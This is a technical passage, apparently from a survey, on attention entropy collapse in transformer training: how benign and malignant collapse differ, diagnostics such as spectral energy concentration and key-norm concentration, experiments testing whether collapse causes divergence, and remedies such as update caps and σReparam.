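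The maps also affect gradients very differently. The gradient for a token's value vector is the sum of the gradients from all the queries, each weighted by that query's attention to the token. In the benign map, each value vector gets the gradient from one query, while in the malignant map the first token's value vector gets the gradients from all four queries and the others get none. In a text of 1,000 tokens, one value vector could get the gradients from all 1,000 queries. Qi and colleagues describe the result as zero gradient at most positions and large, noisy gradients at a few.

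Exact rank is a poor way to distinguish the maps in practice. Under a causal mask, a map always has full rank, however similar its rows are, because softmax gives every visible token a nonzero weight. Stable rank, the sum of the squared entries divided by the square of the largest singular value, does distinguish them. It is 4 for the benign map and 1 for the malignant one.

For a map with almost zero entropy, the stable rank is about 1 divided by the largest average weight that any token receives, which takes even less compute to calculate. That average is 1/4 in the benign map and 1 in the malignant one. This approximation is valid only for sharp heads. A completely uniform map also has a stable rank of 1, so the rank needs to be interpreted together with entropy.

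An extreme sink head in a healthy language model has the same kind of attention map as malignant collapse, so low entropy and low rank together do not prove failure. A sink head usually has a short value vector at the sink and a stable query-key norm, whereas the norm grew rapidly in the failed runs of Qi and colleagues.

Zhai and colleagues write that the attention map stays high rank in entropy collapse, but the figure they refer to plots entropy, spectral norm and gradient norm, not rank. Qi and colleagues, however, show the maps themselves becoming sparse and low rank as training fails. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of rank, since a map with nearly identical rows can still have full exact rank.

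### Spectral energy concentration

Qi and colleagues trace malignant collapse to the singular values of W, the query-key product. They measure how much of the matrix lies in its strongest directions with an index called spectral energy concentration:

SEC(d, s) = (σ₁² + … + σₛ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²)

Here d is the head dimension, and the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest. If a head of dimension 64 has equal singular values, its top four directions hold 4/64 of the energy, so SEC(64, 4) is about 0.06. Qi and colleagues describe the energy as highly concentrated when the value is above 0.99. In their crashed model, nearly all the energy lay in fewer than ten directions, while a successful model spread it over many more.

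The extreme case shows why concentration can produce a malignant map. If one singular value σ dominates, W is close to σuvᵀ for two fixed vectors u and v, and the logit is proportional to

σ (u·xᵢ)(v·xⱼ)

Every query now ranks the tokens by a single number, v·xⱼ. If u·xᵢ is positive, the query attends most to the token with the largest value of v·xⱼ, and if it is negative, to the token with the smallest. As σ grows, each query's attention concentrates on one of these two tokens (the same one for every query if u·xᵢ always has the same sign). The attention map then has almost zero entropy and a rank of at most about 2, however long the sequence is. This example has no causal mask, as in a vision transformer.

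Benign collapse needs energy spread over many directions, along with queries and keys that give each token a high score with itself. In a simplified model with random token vectors and a symmetric W, Qi and colleagues prove that a token's average score with itself is the sum of the singular values, while its average score with any other token is zero. Individual scores vary around these averages. With 64 equal singular values of size λ, the self-score averages 64λ and scores with other tokens have a standard deviation of 8λ, so a token's highest score is almost always with itself. With only one non-zero singular value, both figures are λ, and another token often scores higher.

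Their general theorem states that if the token vectors and W both have low rank, and W has a few very large singular values, the map will probably be sparse and low rank. The proof assumes that softmax does not raise the rank, which is not true in general. For example, with four tokens, if the logit for query i and token j is 10 × (2ij − j²), the logit matrix has rank 2. But 2ij − j² equals i² − (i − j)², so each query's logit is highest for its own token, by at least 10, and softmax produces almost exactly the benign map, with rank 4. The same formula works for any number of tokens. A concentrated W is therefore a warning sign, but it does not guarantee a malignant map.

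Qi and colleagues also propose that a feedback loop makes concentration worse. Each pair of tokens contributes a multiple of xᵢxⱼᵀ to the gradient of W. If the token vectors lie in only a few directions, the gradient does too, and updates strengthen those directions in W. Attention then concentrates on fewer tokens, the outputs become more alike, and the next layer receives even less varied token vectors.

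The index requires all of a head's singular values, but these can be computed without forming the full matrix W, which has one row and one column for each component of a token vector. Huang and colleagues reduce each of the two weight matrices to a small square block whose size is the head dimension. The product of these blocks has the same non-zero singular values as W. In their timings, this cut the calculation for a matrix of size 2,000 from 1.5 seconds to 0.03 seconds.

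Doubling W leaves the concentration index unchanged, so the spectral norm is still needed to measure size. In the failed vision run of Qi and colleagues, the norm rose gradually and then jumped to about 200,000 as the loss diverged. In a successful run of a larger vision transformer, it reached 16,000 and then oscillated around that level. For the small GPT model, the norm was about 60 in a successful run and 20,000 in a failed one. A healthy value for one architecture can be close to a failing value for another, so a sudden acceleration in the norm is more informative than any fixed threshold.

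### A cap on the size of updates

To stop singular values from growing too fast, Qi and colleagues limit how much one update can change a weight matrix. Let α be the learning rate and U the update direction that the optimiser proposes. Weyl's inequality gives

σ₁(W − αU) ≤ σ₁(W) + α σ₁(U)

Here W stands for any single weight matrix, such as W_q, and not for the query-key product. If α σ₁(U) is more than a small fraction τ of σ₁(W), their optimiser, AdamW2, reduces the learning rate for that matrix and that step to

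α = τ σ₁(W) / σ₁(U)

The limit τ on the relative change in a matrix's spectral norm per update is typically 0.004 or 0.005. Suppose a matrix has a spectral norm of 10, the proposed direction has a norm of 100, and the learning rate is 0.001. The update could change the matrix's norm by 0.1, or 1%. With τ at 0.004, the largest allowed change is 0.04, so the optimiser cuts the learning rate to 0.0004. Estimating both norms takes two or three rounds of power iteration per step.

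The cap limits how fast a weight matrix's norm can grow, but not how large it can become. At 0.4% per step, a norm can still double in 174 steps. Even so, the cap was enough to replace warmup in the experiments. With the cap and no warmup, the base vision transformer reached 80.6% accuracy and the small GPT model reached a loss of 2.840. The ordinary optimiser reached 80.2% and 2.848 with warmup, and crashed without it. Because the cap applies to weight matrices throughout the network, its success does not show that concentration in the query-key product caused the crashes.

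### When a fall in entropy is learning

Healthy training also produces sudden falls in entropy. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads on a task whose correct attention pattern they knew. The model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depended on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even, so the model had to find those three among the 16.

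The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, each time because the model had learned to predict another output bit. During one of these drops, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the entropy of two heads fell sharply and their attention changed from roughly uniform to the correct pattern for that bit.

The entropy need not fall to zero in such a case. A head that attends equally to three bits has an entropy of 1.10 nats, compared with 2.77 nats if it attends equally to all 16. Baherwani and colleagues averaged the attention weights over a batch of examples before computing entropy, which can make a head's attention look broader than it is. Here the correct positions were the same in every example, so averaging should have raised the entropy very little.

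Similar changes appeared in the Pythia language models. At the checkpoint where a model first solved a repetition task, some of its heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy. Copying the new attention patterns into the preceding checkpoint recovered most of the ability to solve the task. This result is much stronger evidence of learning than the timing of the change alone. An engineer who saves frequent checkpoints can run the same test after an unexplained fall in entropy.

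The loss is a simpler check. In the synthetic task, the loss dropped and training then continued, whereas in the failures that Zhai and colleagues describe, it oscillated or diverged. Sink mass is also worth checking, because total entropy can fall steeply in a healthy language model as attention sinks form.

### False alarms from large logits

When training Kimi K2, Moonshot intervened if a logit exceeded 100. Das, Verma and Mishra (2026), in *Muon-RT*, show that this threshold can be badly suited to another model. They measured the largest logit of every head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a trained language model, on 24 prompts. The largest was about 4,800, and 26 to 28 heads exceeded 100. These were sink heads, whose large logits came from the constant bias terms added to queries and keys.

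The model nevertheless fine-tuned stably. With each of three optimisers, its largest logit stayed within 1% of the original value, and the norms of the query and key weights changed by less than 0.05%. An alarm set at 100 would have been triggered at every step. For their clipping baseline, Das and colleagues instead set each head's threshold at 1.1 times the largest logit it produced in the first ten steps. This relative threshold makes sense for fine-tuning a model that already works, but at the start of training from scratch there is no healthy level to compare with.

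A query's attention can be broad even when its logits are large, for example if they are all close to 4,800. The gap between the query's largest logit and its average logit is a better guide to sharpness. Absolute size can still affect numerical accuracy. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 4,800 are 32 apart, so software that stored logits in that format would lose most of the smaller differences between them.

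### Key-norm concentration

Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, proposes a monitor that needs only the key vectors. For a text of L tokens with keys k₁, …, k_L, it is

μ_K = L × maxⱼ ‖kⱼ‖² / Σⱼ ‖kⱼ‖²

The value is 1 when all the keys have the same length and L when one key accounts for the whole total. The idea is that a head with one very long key may concentrate its attention on that key. Computing the value takes one maximum and one sum per head. Across 5,888 heads in 16 language models, the average was 1.5, and 99.8% of heads were at or below 5, which Lee suggests as a warning threshold. The highest value, 26, came from a head in OPT-350m, a model from a family with documented training instabilities.

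The evidence for using Lee's threshold as a training alarm is weak, because Lee derived it from trained models and has not tested it during training. Randomly initialised models also average about 1.5, so a head can have a normal value without having learned anything.

Key-norm concentration, μ_K, would miss a collapse in which all the keys grow together. If every key doubles in length, every logit doubles too, which has the same effect as halving the temperature, but μ_K does not change. μ_K can also miss heads that focus on one token because that token's key points in the right direction, as sink keys often do. All the heads that Lee measured in smaller Qwen2.5 models had a μ_K of 5 or less, even though the 7-billion-parameter model has sink logits in the thousands.

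### Can any monitor give warning before the loss moves?

Zhai and colleagues describe entropy collapse and instability as appearing together, so the collapse gives no advance warning. Qi and colleagues likewise saw the spectral norm jump when the loss diverged. The norm rose gradually beforehand, but it also rises in successful runs, so the rise is hard to use as a warning.

Huang and colleagues did get an early warning in a controlled experiment, using a different measurement. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active per token, and deliberately corrupted the arithmetic in FlashAttention's backward pass, which computes gradients. Earlier work had shown that low-precision errors there can push weight updates repeatedly in the same few directions. They therefore monitored the change in the attention layers' weights over the previous 500 steps instead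 of the weights themselves, which still consist largely of random starting values.

For the most severe fault, the stable rank of the recent weight changes showed the problem about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, near step 19,000. At step 15,000, it was only 51% of its value in a healthy run, while the stable rank of the weights themselves was 96% of the healthy value. Loss and gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on a language test was still improving.

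Milder faults were easier to see in the query-key product than in the separate matrices. Huang and colleagues counted how many directions the changes effectively used by applying the formula for effective token count to the squared singular values. One fault raised the loss near step 36,000. At step 35,000, the count was 17% below the healthy run's when calculated from the query and key matrices, and 26% below when calculated from the change in their product.

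The method requires a healthy run for comparison, because healthy updates can also have low rank and a low value means little on its own. Few teams can afford to train a large model twice. Huang and colleagues also knew which fault they had introduced and designed the monitor to detect it. They did not test attention entropy, so their result does not show whether entropy would have given an earlier or later warning. It also does not show how the monitor would respond to a collapse caused by a high learning rate.

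### Patterns and likely readings

| Pattern | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A few heads sharpen as the loss drops and stays down | The model has learned a new attention pattern | Whether the heads attend to useful tokens |
| Total entropy falls, but entropy without the sink stays level | A sink is forming | Sink mass and the length of the sink's value vector |
| Entropy is near zero, each token attends to itself, and the loss is steady | Benign collapse | Whether the model needs the head |
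| Entropy is near zero, most queries attend to the same few tokens, the query-key norm accelerates, and the loss oscillates or rises | Malignant collapse | Spectral energy concentration, and the last checkpoint before the norm accelerated |
| Entropy dips and recovers as the loss oscillates | Brief instability, perhaps from a learning rate near its limit | Individual heads, especially in deep layers |
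| Gradients spike in the early layers while entropy stays level | Instability from another source | The input layers and the current batch of data |
| Entropy is near its maximum and the tokens' representations become alike | Rank collapse | Gradients of the queries and keys |
| Logits are very large but stable | Established sink heads | The gap between the largest and average logits |
| Recent weight changes use fewer directions than in a healthy run, while the loss still falls | A possible numerical fault | The same steps at higher precision |

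## Establishing whether collapse causes divergence

Entropy collapse and divergence often appear together, and there are three possible explanations:

- **The collapse hypothesis:** near-zero entropy itself makes training unstable.
- **The logit hypothesis:** growing logits make attention sharp, and they also destabilise training by another route, such as making the loss more sensitive to small changes in the weights.
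- **The symptom hypothesis:** training becomes unstable for some other reason, and the erratic weight updates then make attention collapse.

These explanations call for different responses. If low entropy causes divergence, an engineer can penalise it directly. If large logits are the cause, raising entropy without shrinking the logits may leave the run just as likely to diverge. If collapse is only a symptom, the engineer has to find the underlying problem.

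Softmax computes the attention weights from the logits, so an experiment that changes entropy usually changes the logits too. The hypotheses predict different results for only some interventions.

| Intervention | Collapse hypothesis | Logit hypothesis | Symptom hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the logits in a stable run until entropy collapses | Unstable | Unstable | Stable |
| Keep entropy up while the logits grow | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |
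| Stop the logits growing while the original fault continues | Stable | Stable | Unstable |

### How the logits limit entropy

Zhai and colleagues prove how low entropy can go for logits of a given size. Treat one query's logits for T tokens as a vector, and suppose its length is at most σ. Then

H ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)e^(−g)) + g(T − 1)e^(−g) / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−g))

where g = σ√(T/(T − 1)), which is only slightly larger than σ in a long text.

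The proof looks for the lowest entropy among all logit vectors of length σ or less. At the minimum, the derivative of entropy has to balance the constraint on length. This condition forces all the positive logits to be equal and all the negative ones to be equal, so the vector contains only two different values. Entropy is lowest when one logit is positive and the other T − 1 are negative:

- the leader has a logit of σ√(1 − 1/T)
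- every other token has a logit of −σ/√(T(T − 1))

The gap between them is g. This is the same pattern as the head with a lead of 5. Putting a lead of g into H = ln Z − μ gives the bound. Since this pattern reaches the bound, no stronger bound is possible.

A vision transformer that splits an image into 196 patches and adds one summary token has T = 197. The bound then gives the following minimum values.

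| Largest allowed length of the logit vector | Lowest possible entropy (nats) | Effective token count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 197 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 189 |
| 5 | 3.67 | 39 |
| 7 | 1.21 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |

As σ grows, the minimum entropy hardly changes at first and then falls steeply. For large σ it shrinks roughly in proportion to Tσe^(−σ), so moderate growth in the logits can make collapse possible.

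Large logits permit collapse but do not force it, because attention stays uniform if they are all equal.

For a whole head, Zhai and colleagues define σ as the spectral norm of the query-key product times that of XXᵀ, where X is the matrix of token vectors. This makes the guarantee very weak in practice. Layer normalisation gives a token vector with 768 components a length of about √768, so XXᵀ has a spectral norm of at least 768. Even after the usual division by √64, a query-key norm of about 0.1 brings σ to about 10. Successful vision runs have had norms in the thousands, so the bound cannot be used to predict when a head will collapse. The bound also doesn't involve the loss, so it provides no evidence for any of the three hypotheses over the others.

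### Forcing a collapse in a stable run

Zhai and colleagues therefore tried to cause a collapse. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a normally stable recipe. At the start of a chosen epoch, they lowered the attention temperature in every layer from 1 to 0.1, which multiplied all the attention logits by ten.

They also measured the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the weights move in the steepest-curving direction. High curvature can make an optimiser overshoot. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ at each step. If λ exceeds 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. For a simplified version of the optimiser AdamW with momentum setting β₁, the limit is

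(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

With the usual β₁ of 0.9, this equals 38/η. At a learning rate of 0.001, for example, the limit is 38,000.

When the temperature dropped at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, attention entropy in the first layer fell to near zero. Curvature rose past the limit and training became unstable. The same change at epoch 50 caused a smaller fall in entropy, and curvature stayed below the limit. The model recovered, but its accuracy remained lower than in an undisturbed run.

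Runs with an intervention at epoch 30 or 80 also recovered. The result for epoch 20 is unclear because the figure caption lists that run among both the runs that collapsed and those that recovered.

In a second experiment, Zhai and colleagues changed the temperature at epoch 10. At temperatures below 0.15, entropy fell sharply, curvature became excessive and training became unstable. At temperatures between 0.16 and 1, entropy fell moderately and the model recovered. They also raised the temperature to 100 to check whether any sudden change would do the same damage. Entropy rose and accuracy dropped, but the model recovered.

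The other two hypotheses can explain the epoch-10 result, but the symptom hypothesis cannot, because the run was stable until the researchers sharpened its attention.

### What else the temperature changes

Lowering the temperature reduces entropy, but it also resembles a sudden increase in the learning rate for attention. If u is an original logit and softmax receives u/τ, the chain rule multiplies the gradient with respect to u by 1/τ. At τ = 0.1, the gradient is ten times as large for the same attention weights, and the curvature with respect to u is 100 times as large. AdamW largely adjusts for the size of gradients, but an update of a given size to the query weights still moves the logits that enter softmax ten times as far.

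Raising the temperature to 100 does not control for this, because it reduces the effect of updates to the queries and keys. A better control would lower the temperature and slow those updates by the same factor.

The recovery at epoch 50 shows that a tenfold increase in the logits does not always cause instability. Entropy fell less at that point, which fits the collapse hypothesis, but curvature also rose less, so either could explain the recovery. The cut-off near 0.15 is ambiguous too, because entropy and curvature both changed sharply there.

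The curvature limit is also approximate. The simplified AdamW gives each parameter its own step size, so the limit strictly applies to curvature rescaled by those step sizes, whereas Zhai and colleagues define their measure without rescaling. A large jump in curvature is still a plausible cause of the failure, but crossing 38/η is weaker evidence for this than it appears.

They acknowledge in their conclusion that it is still unclear whether entropy collapse and instability are causally related. That caution is justified, because the experiment shows that suddenly sharpening attention can destabilise training, but not which consequence of the sharpening is responsible.

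### Variance and entropy

Hong and Lee argue that softmax is prone to collapse because its entropy is sensitive to the variance of the logits. Suppose a query's N logits are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². (Here σ is a standard deviation, not the length limit in the entropy bound.) When the variance is small, the expected entropy is approximately

H ≈ ln N − (N − 1)σ²/(2N)

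The derivative in their printed theorem, −E[Σᵢ zᵢ²pᵢ], where zᵢ is a logit and pᵢ its attention weight, contradicts this expansion. Differentiating the expansion gives −(N − 1)/(2N), which is close to −0.5 in a long text. The printed expression instead approaches zero as the logits shrink. The last line of the proof in their appendix has the correct form:

dH/dσ² = −E[Var(z)]/(2σ²)

Here Var(z) is the variance of the logits under the attention weights. When σ² is small, the weights are almost uniform and the expected value of Var(z) is close to σ²(N − 1)/N, so the two results agree. The correct form also follows from the temperature identity, because multiplying a fixed set of logits by σ is the same as setting the temperature to 1/σ. The error does not affect the conclusion that entropy falls as the variance of normally distributed logits rises.

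Hong and Lee illustrate this with one query and 200 tokens, where entropy can be at most 5.3 nats. Entropy falls from 4.9 nats at a standard deviation of 1 to 3.7 at 2, 2.3 at 4 and 0.012 at 8.

Entropy also depends on the shape of the logit distribution. If 100 of the logits are 10 and the other 100 are −10, their standard deviation is 10, but 100 tokens share nearly all the attention equally, so entropy is 4.6 nats. High variance, like a large logit norm, allows collapse but doesn't guarantee it.

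Hong and Lee saw entropy fall and gradients grow during the training of a language model with 1 billion parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 774 million. They also trained a five-layer model with only attention layers on a small regression task. Early in training, its entropy fell to zero, and at the same step its gradients exploded and its loss spiked. Collapse can therefore happen without the other parts of a transformer, but the experiment doesn't show which event came first because they all occurred at the same step.

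Two alternative forms of attention kept entropy high and trained more stably. One normalised the queries and keys, and the other replaced softmax with a different function. Both changes also affect how logits grow or how gradients flow, so these results do not show whether higher entropy caused the stability.

### Why gradients can explode and vanish at once

Hong and Lee also propose a way for collapse to cause instability. The attention matrix has one row of weights for each query, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a text of N tokens, this norm is 1 if every row is uniform and √N if every row puts all its weight on one token. With 768 tokens, √N is about 28. The norm appears in an upper bound on how strongly the layer's output responds to changes in its input, so collapse allows larger gradients.

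An upper bound on gradient size can rise without the gradients growing. Hong and Lee say an appendix confirms the link between the norm and gradient size, but the test there compares the entropy and norm of randomly drawn attention weights. It does not measure gradients from training.

The Frobenius norm also fails to separate benign from malignant collapse, because it depends only on how sharp each row is. The spectral norm of P distinguishes them, and it limits how much attention can amplify the gradient for the value vectors. The following table compares four patterns for 100 tokens. Its last column gives the Frobenius norm of the matrix of softmax derivatives for each query.

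| Attention pattern | Frobenius norm of P | Spectral norm of P | Size of softmax derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Each token attends to itself | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Every token attends to the first | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Every token splits its weight between the same two | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.50 |

In malignant collapse, one value vector receives the gradients from all 100 queries. The overall gradient is ten times as large as in benign collapse if those gradients all point in the same direction, and about the same size if their directions are random.

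The gradient for queries and keys passes through the softmax derivative, which vanishes when one token has all the weight. A collapsed head can therefore send large gradients to the value weights and earlier layers while its own query and key weights receive almost none.

In practice, the query and key weights may still change, because a query with two tokens nearly tied for the highest attention score produces a large gradient, especially if the key vectors are long. AdamW also divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so even a persistently tiny gradient can produce a noticeable update.

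This is a plausible way for collapse to cause divergence, particularly when many queries attend to the same token. To confirm it, researchers would need to show that gradients through the values grow before the loss does, and that limiting these gradients prevents divergence.

### Starting with large logits

A model can also begin training with sharp attention if its initial query and key weights are large enough. Giorlandino and Goldt write the standard deviation of the initial logits as β√(ln T), where T is the number of tokens, and find that the threshold for sharp attention in the first layer is β = √2. For 1,024 tokens, this is a standard deviation of 3.7.

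A rough calculation for independent logits shows where √2 comes from. The largest of T normal logits is about √(2 ln T) standard deviations above the mean, so its exponential is about T^(√2β). The expected sum of all the exponentials is T^(1 + β²/2). The difference between the exponents is

1 + β²/2 − √2β = (1 − β/√2)²

This difference is positive for β below √2, so the largest term is a negligible share of the sum in a long text. At √2 the difference is zero. Above √2, the expected sum depends on logits so large that they almost never occur among T draws, and the terms from a few of the largest logits make up most of a query's actual sum.

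In texts of ordinary length the transition is gradual, and departures from the theory begin at about half the threshold. A standard initialisation in the experiments had a β of about 0.02, far below even that point, so an ordinary model would reach the concentrated region only if its logits grew a great deal during training.

Giorlandino and Goldt tested their predictions by training BERT-style models on short children's stories. The main text describes 60-layer models, but the appendix specifies that the runs with entropy collapse had 12 layers and a β of 1.8. They chose the shallower models so that rank collapse could not explain a failure. These models failed to train at all three residual strengths they tried, while 60-layer models with a β of 0.02 trained well if their residual connections were strong enough.

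Above the threshold, the theory predicts that the squared attention weights in the first layer sum to 1 − √2/β on average. At β = 1.8 this is 0.21, which corresponds to about five effective tokens. The starting attention was therefore concentrated on a few random tokens rather than on one.

These runs are further evidence against the symptom hypothesis, since attention was sharp before training began. However, Giorlandino and Goldt produced the low entropy by enlarging the logits, so the result fits both remaining hypotheses. The result also concerns failure to learn rather than divergence. They suggest that escaping the random attention patterns would take too long. They also clipped large gradients, which could have hidden an explosion.

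The learning rate also affected the outcome, since reducing it from 0.0005 to 0.0001 partly mitigated the collapse in a one-layer model. Large initial logits therefore do not fully determine how training goes.

Their analysis of query gradients also fits the two-route explanation once an error in the printed formula is corrected. Let S₂ and S₃ be the sums of a query's squared and cubed attention weights. For unrelated token vectors, the printed formula makes the squared gradient proportional to S₂ − 2S₃, which is −1 when one token has all the weight, but a squared gradient cannot be negative. Expanding the terms in their derivation gives S₂ − 2S₃ + S₂², the square of the last column in the table above. Query gradients therefore vanish when attention is completely concentrated and when it is uniform over a very long text. A model that starts with uniform attention can still learn because its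 residual connections carry gradients to the token embeddings, and the resulting updates soon make the token vectors less random.

### Slowing the upper layers

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) test the collapse hypothesis more directly in *Learning Less Is More*. They propose that the upper layers of a language model can settle into sharp attention patterns before the lower layers have learned stable features. To prevent this, they cut the learning rate for queries and keys in the upper half of the model to a quarter of its normal value, then restored it once the lower layers had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token, about 4% of the way through training.

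In a GPT-style model with 270 million parameters, this reduced perplexity from 26.80 to 26.30 on average over three runs. The modified model also reached the original model's final loss with 13% fewer training tokens. Halving the learning rate for the whole model raised perplexity to 31.4, so the improvement did not come from slower learning in general.

The modified model also relied much less on its upper-layer attention patterns. Zhu and colleagues set the queries and keys in the upper layers to zero, which makes attention in those layers uniform. After 3% of training, this change raised the original model's perplexity by 82 and the modified model's by 0.35. At the end of training, the increases were 146 and 17.

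They then tried to raise entropy without changing the learning rate, by adding a penalty to the loss whenever average entropy in the upper layers fell below 0.80 (apparently on a scale from 0 to 1). The next table compares this entropy floor with two levels of slowing. Entropy and average logit size are from 3% of the way through training, and each gain is relative to the control run in the same comparison.

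| Change | Upper-layer entropy | Upper-layer logit size | Perplexity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 1.31 | – |
| Entropy floor | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Upper queries and keys at half speed | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Upper queries and keys at quarter speed | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The floor gave about a tenth of the improvement from quarter-speed learning, but it also raised entropy only about half as much. The half-speed run is a fairer comparison because its entropy and logits were close to those in the run with the floor, and its gain was still six times as large. The floor's gain was about the same size as the variation between control runs with different random seeds.

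Low entropy by itself therefore seems to explain little of the harm. Logit size at a single checkpoint does not explain it either, since the two runs had similar values. How quickly the queries and keys were learned, or which attention patterns they ended up producing, seems to matter more. The penalty could also have had side effects, because it adds its own gradients and pushes every upper head towards broader attention, including any that need to be sharp.

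The benefit of the slower learning rate depended on the model's design. Many newer models use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two signals together for each token. Adding these layers to the GPT-style model reduced the gain to between 0.05 and 0.11. Zhu and colleagues found that early in training, gated layers made smaller changes to the token vectors that the upper layers read, which kept the upper logits smaller. The gated layers thus prevented the problem at an earlier point in the model, leaving little for the slower learning rate to improve.

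These results do not show what causes divergence, because the original models trained successfully, though they ended with higher perplexity. They are still evidence that higher entropy does not necessarily bring the benefits of whatever change normally produces it.

### Tracing a low-precision failure

Runs that failed provide stronger evidence. In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied small GPT-2 models that trained normally at first and then collapsed, meaning their loss rose and did not recover. The original fault was numerical and came from a modified version of FlashAttention that stored its running totals in the 16-bit format bfloat16. All six runs with this version collapsed between steps 700 and 1,400. When the totals were kept in 32-bit precision instead, neither of two runs had collapsed by step 4,900.

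To find out how the fault caused the failure, they computed the gradients twice at every step, once with the faulty software and once with accurate arithmetic, and used the accurate gradients for only one part of the model. Correcting only the query and key gradients prevented collapse in all eight runs, across four model designs. When they corrected only the feed-forward gradients, seven of eight runs still collapsed, and the eighth stopped improving at a poor loss.

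The same sequence occurred when the error began outside the queries and keys. Xie and colleagues rounded the gradients of either the feed-forward weights or the value weights to four bits. The spectral norm of the query matrix grew rapidly, and all four runs collapsed. Four matching runs with normalised queries and keys did not collapse, even though the rounding errors continued.

This corresponds to the last row of the table of predictions, and the result contradicts the symptom hypothesis. If large logits were only a by-product of the failure, controlling them would not have stopped the runs from diverging. A fault elsewhere in the model can start the process, but it causes divergence through the queries and keys.

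Small rounding errors can have a large effect if they accumulate in the same direction. Randomly changing the signs of the errors, without changing their size, prevented collapse in all four runs. With the original signs, all five runs collapsed, and so did three runs with errors half as large.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether growth in particular directions was responsible. At each step, they removed the part of the update that lay along the three strongest directions of the query and key matrices, then rescaled the rest to the update's original size. In four runs with this change, the query matrix's norm stayed between 11 and 15, and no run collapsed within 15,900 steps. In four control runs, where they removed an equal amount from other directions, the norm reached 237 to 491, and two runs collapsed in the same period. This is strong evidence that growth in the strongest query and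 key directions helps cause the failure.

The order of events is also consistent with large logits leading to collapse. In one run with a different position encoding, the measure of large logits crossed a threshold of 30 at least 1,500 steps before collapse, while the loss was still normal. In six matched pairs of runs, switching on query-key normalisation at that threshold prevented collapse every time, while every run without it later failed. Crossing the threshold does not reliably indicate a fault, because a run with no fault also crossed it.

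A large query matrix was not harmful in itself. Healthy runs with normalisation reached query-matrix norms well above those at which other runs had collapsed. The logits entering softmax and the gradients coming back from it seem to matter more than the size of the weights.

### Fixes inside and outside softmax

Xie and colleagues then compared several fixes, each applied at the same point in a failing run. Limiting the queries and keys restored healthy training with both random seeds, and the final losses were 3.67 and 3.70. Another fix adjusted the maximum that the software subtracts inside softmax before taking exponentials, but one run still collapsed and the other stalled at a loss of 6.45.

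This contrast provides little evidence about entropy. Changing the number subtracted from every logit changes the rounding errors but not the exact attention weights, so the softmax fix addressed neither large logits nor low entropy.

Another, more informative fix capped the logits inside softmax. It rescued the run only when the backward pass included the cap's derivative, which reduces the gradients that reach the queries and keys through large logits. Including the derivative changes only the gradients; for any given queries and keys, the attention weights and their entropy are the same with or without it. Changing the attention weights was therefore not enough, and the model also needed smaller query and key updates.

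The main experiments tracked logits and weight norms rather than entropy, so they do not show how sharp attention was under either version of the cap. A cap of 30 would still allow almost all the weight to fall on one token. The models were also small, and the failures came from deliberate numerical faults. A run that diverges at full precision because of a high learning rate may fail differently.

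### Which explanations survive

Entropy collapse is not always just a symptom of instability. Sharpening attention can destabilise a stable run, and controlling queries and keys can stop a run from diverging even when its original fault remains. Collapse can still begin as a symptom, because errors elsewhere in the model can start the growth in logits.

The logit hypothesis has the best support, if it includes the gradients and updates that make the logits grow. It explains the low-precision experiments and is consistent with the temperature and initialisation results. But some kinds of instability can occur without entropy collapse, as the vision runs with large gradients in their early layers showed.

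Entropy collapse may cause divergence, but this has not been proven. Sharp attention could still make a failure worse by concentrating value gradients on a few tokens and leaving little signal to correct the head. An unexplained fall in entropy is a good reason to examine the logits and the query and key updates, but a penalty that only raises entropy may not prevent divergence.

A decisive experiment would prevent entropy collapse while letting the logits grow, for example by replacing each attention weight α with 0.8α + 0.2/n, where n is the number of visible tokens. With 197 tokens, entropy would then stay above about 1.5 nats however large the logits became. If runs that normally diverge became stable, that would be the first strong evidence for the collapse hypothesis. If they still diverged as their logits grew, low entropy could not be the main cause.

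## Choosing a way to control attention entropy

Most remedies for entropy collapse affect entropy indirectly, by limiting the weights, the queries and keys, the logits or the size of each update. This is often enough to prevent divergence, since the evidence points to growing logits and query-key updates as the cause more than to low entropy itself. But a model can stay within all of these limits and still have heads that attend to a single token.

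### Limiting the weights

The method that Zhai and colleagues proposed, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = γW / σ(W)

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The spectral norm of Ŵ is therefore always the absolute value of γ. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. It updates its estimate of σ(W) by power iteration.
2. It computes Ŵ and uses it in place of W.
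3. It updates both W and γ by gradient descent.

The estimate adds little computation because it depends only on the weights. After training, engineers can compute Ŵ once and store it, so the model runs at its usual speed.

σReparam addresses a side effect of Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. Adam scales each entry of the gradient by its recent size, so most entries of an update are similar in magnitude, and the update's spectral norm grows with the width of the matrix. If the gradient of a w×w matrix has as much noise as signal, the update's entries average about 0.71 in size before the learning rate is applied. The square root of the sum of their squares is then 0.71w, and the spectral norm is at least that divided by √w, or 0.71√w. For w = 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.001, each update has a spectral norm of at least 0.023. Under σReparam, only γ can change the spectral norm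 of Ŵ, and γ moves by about 0.001 per step whatever the width.

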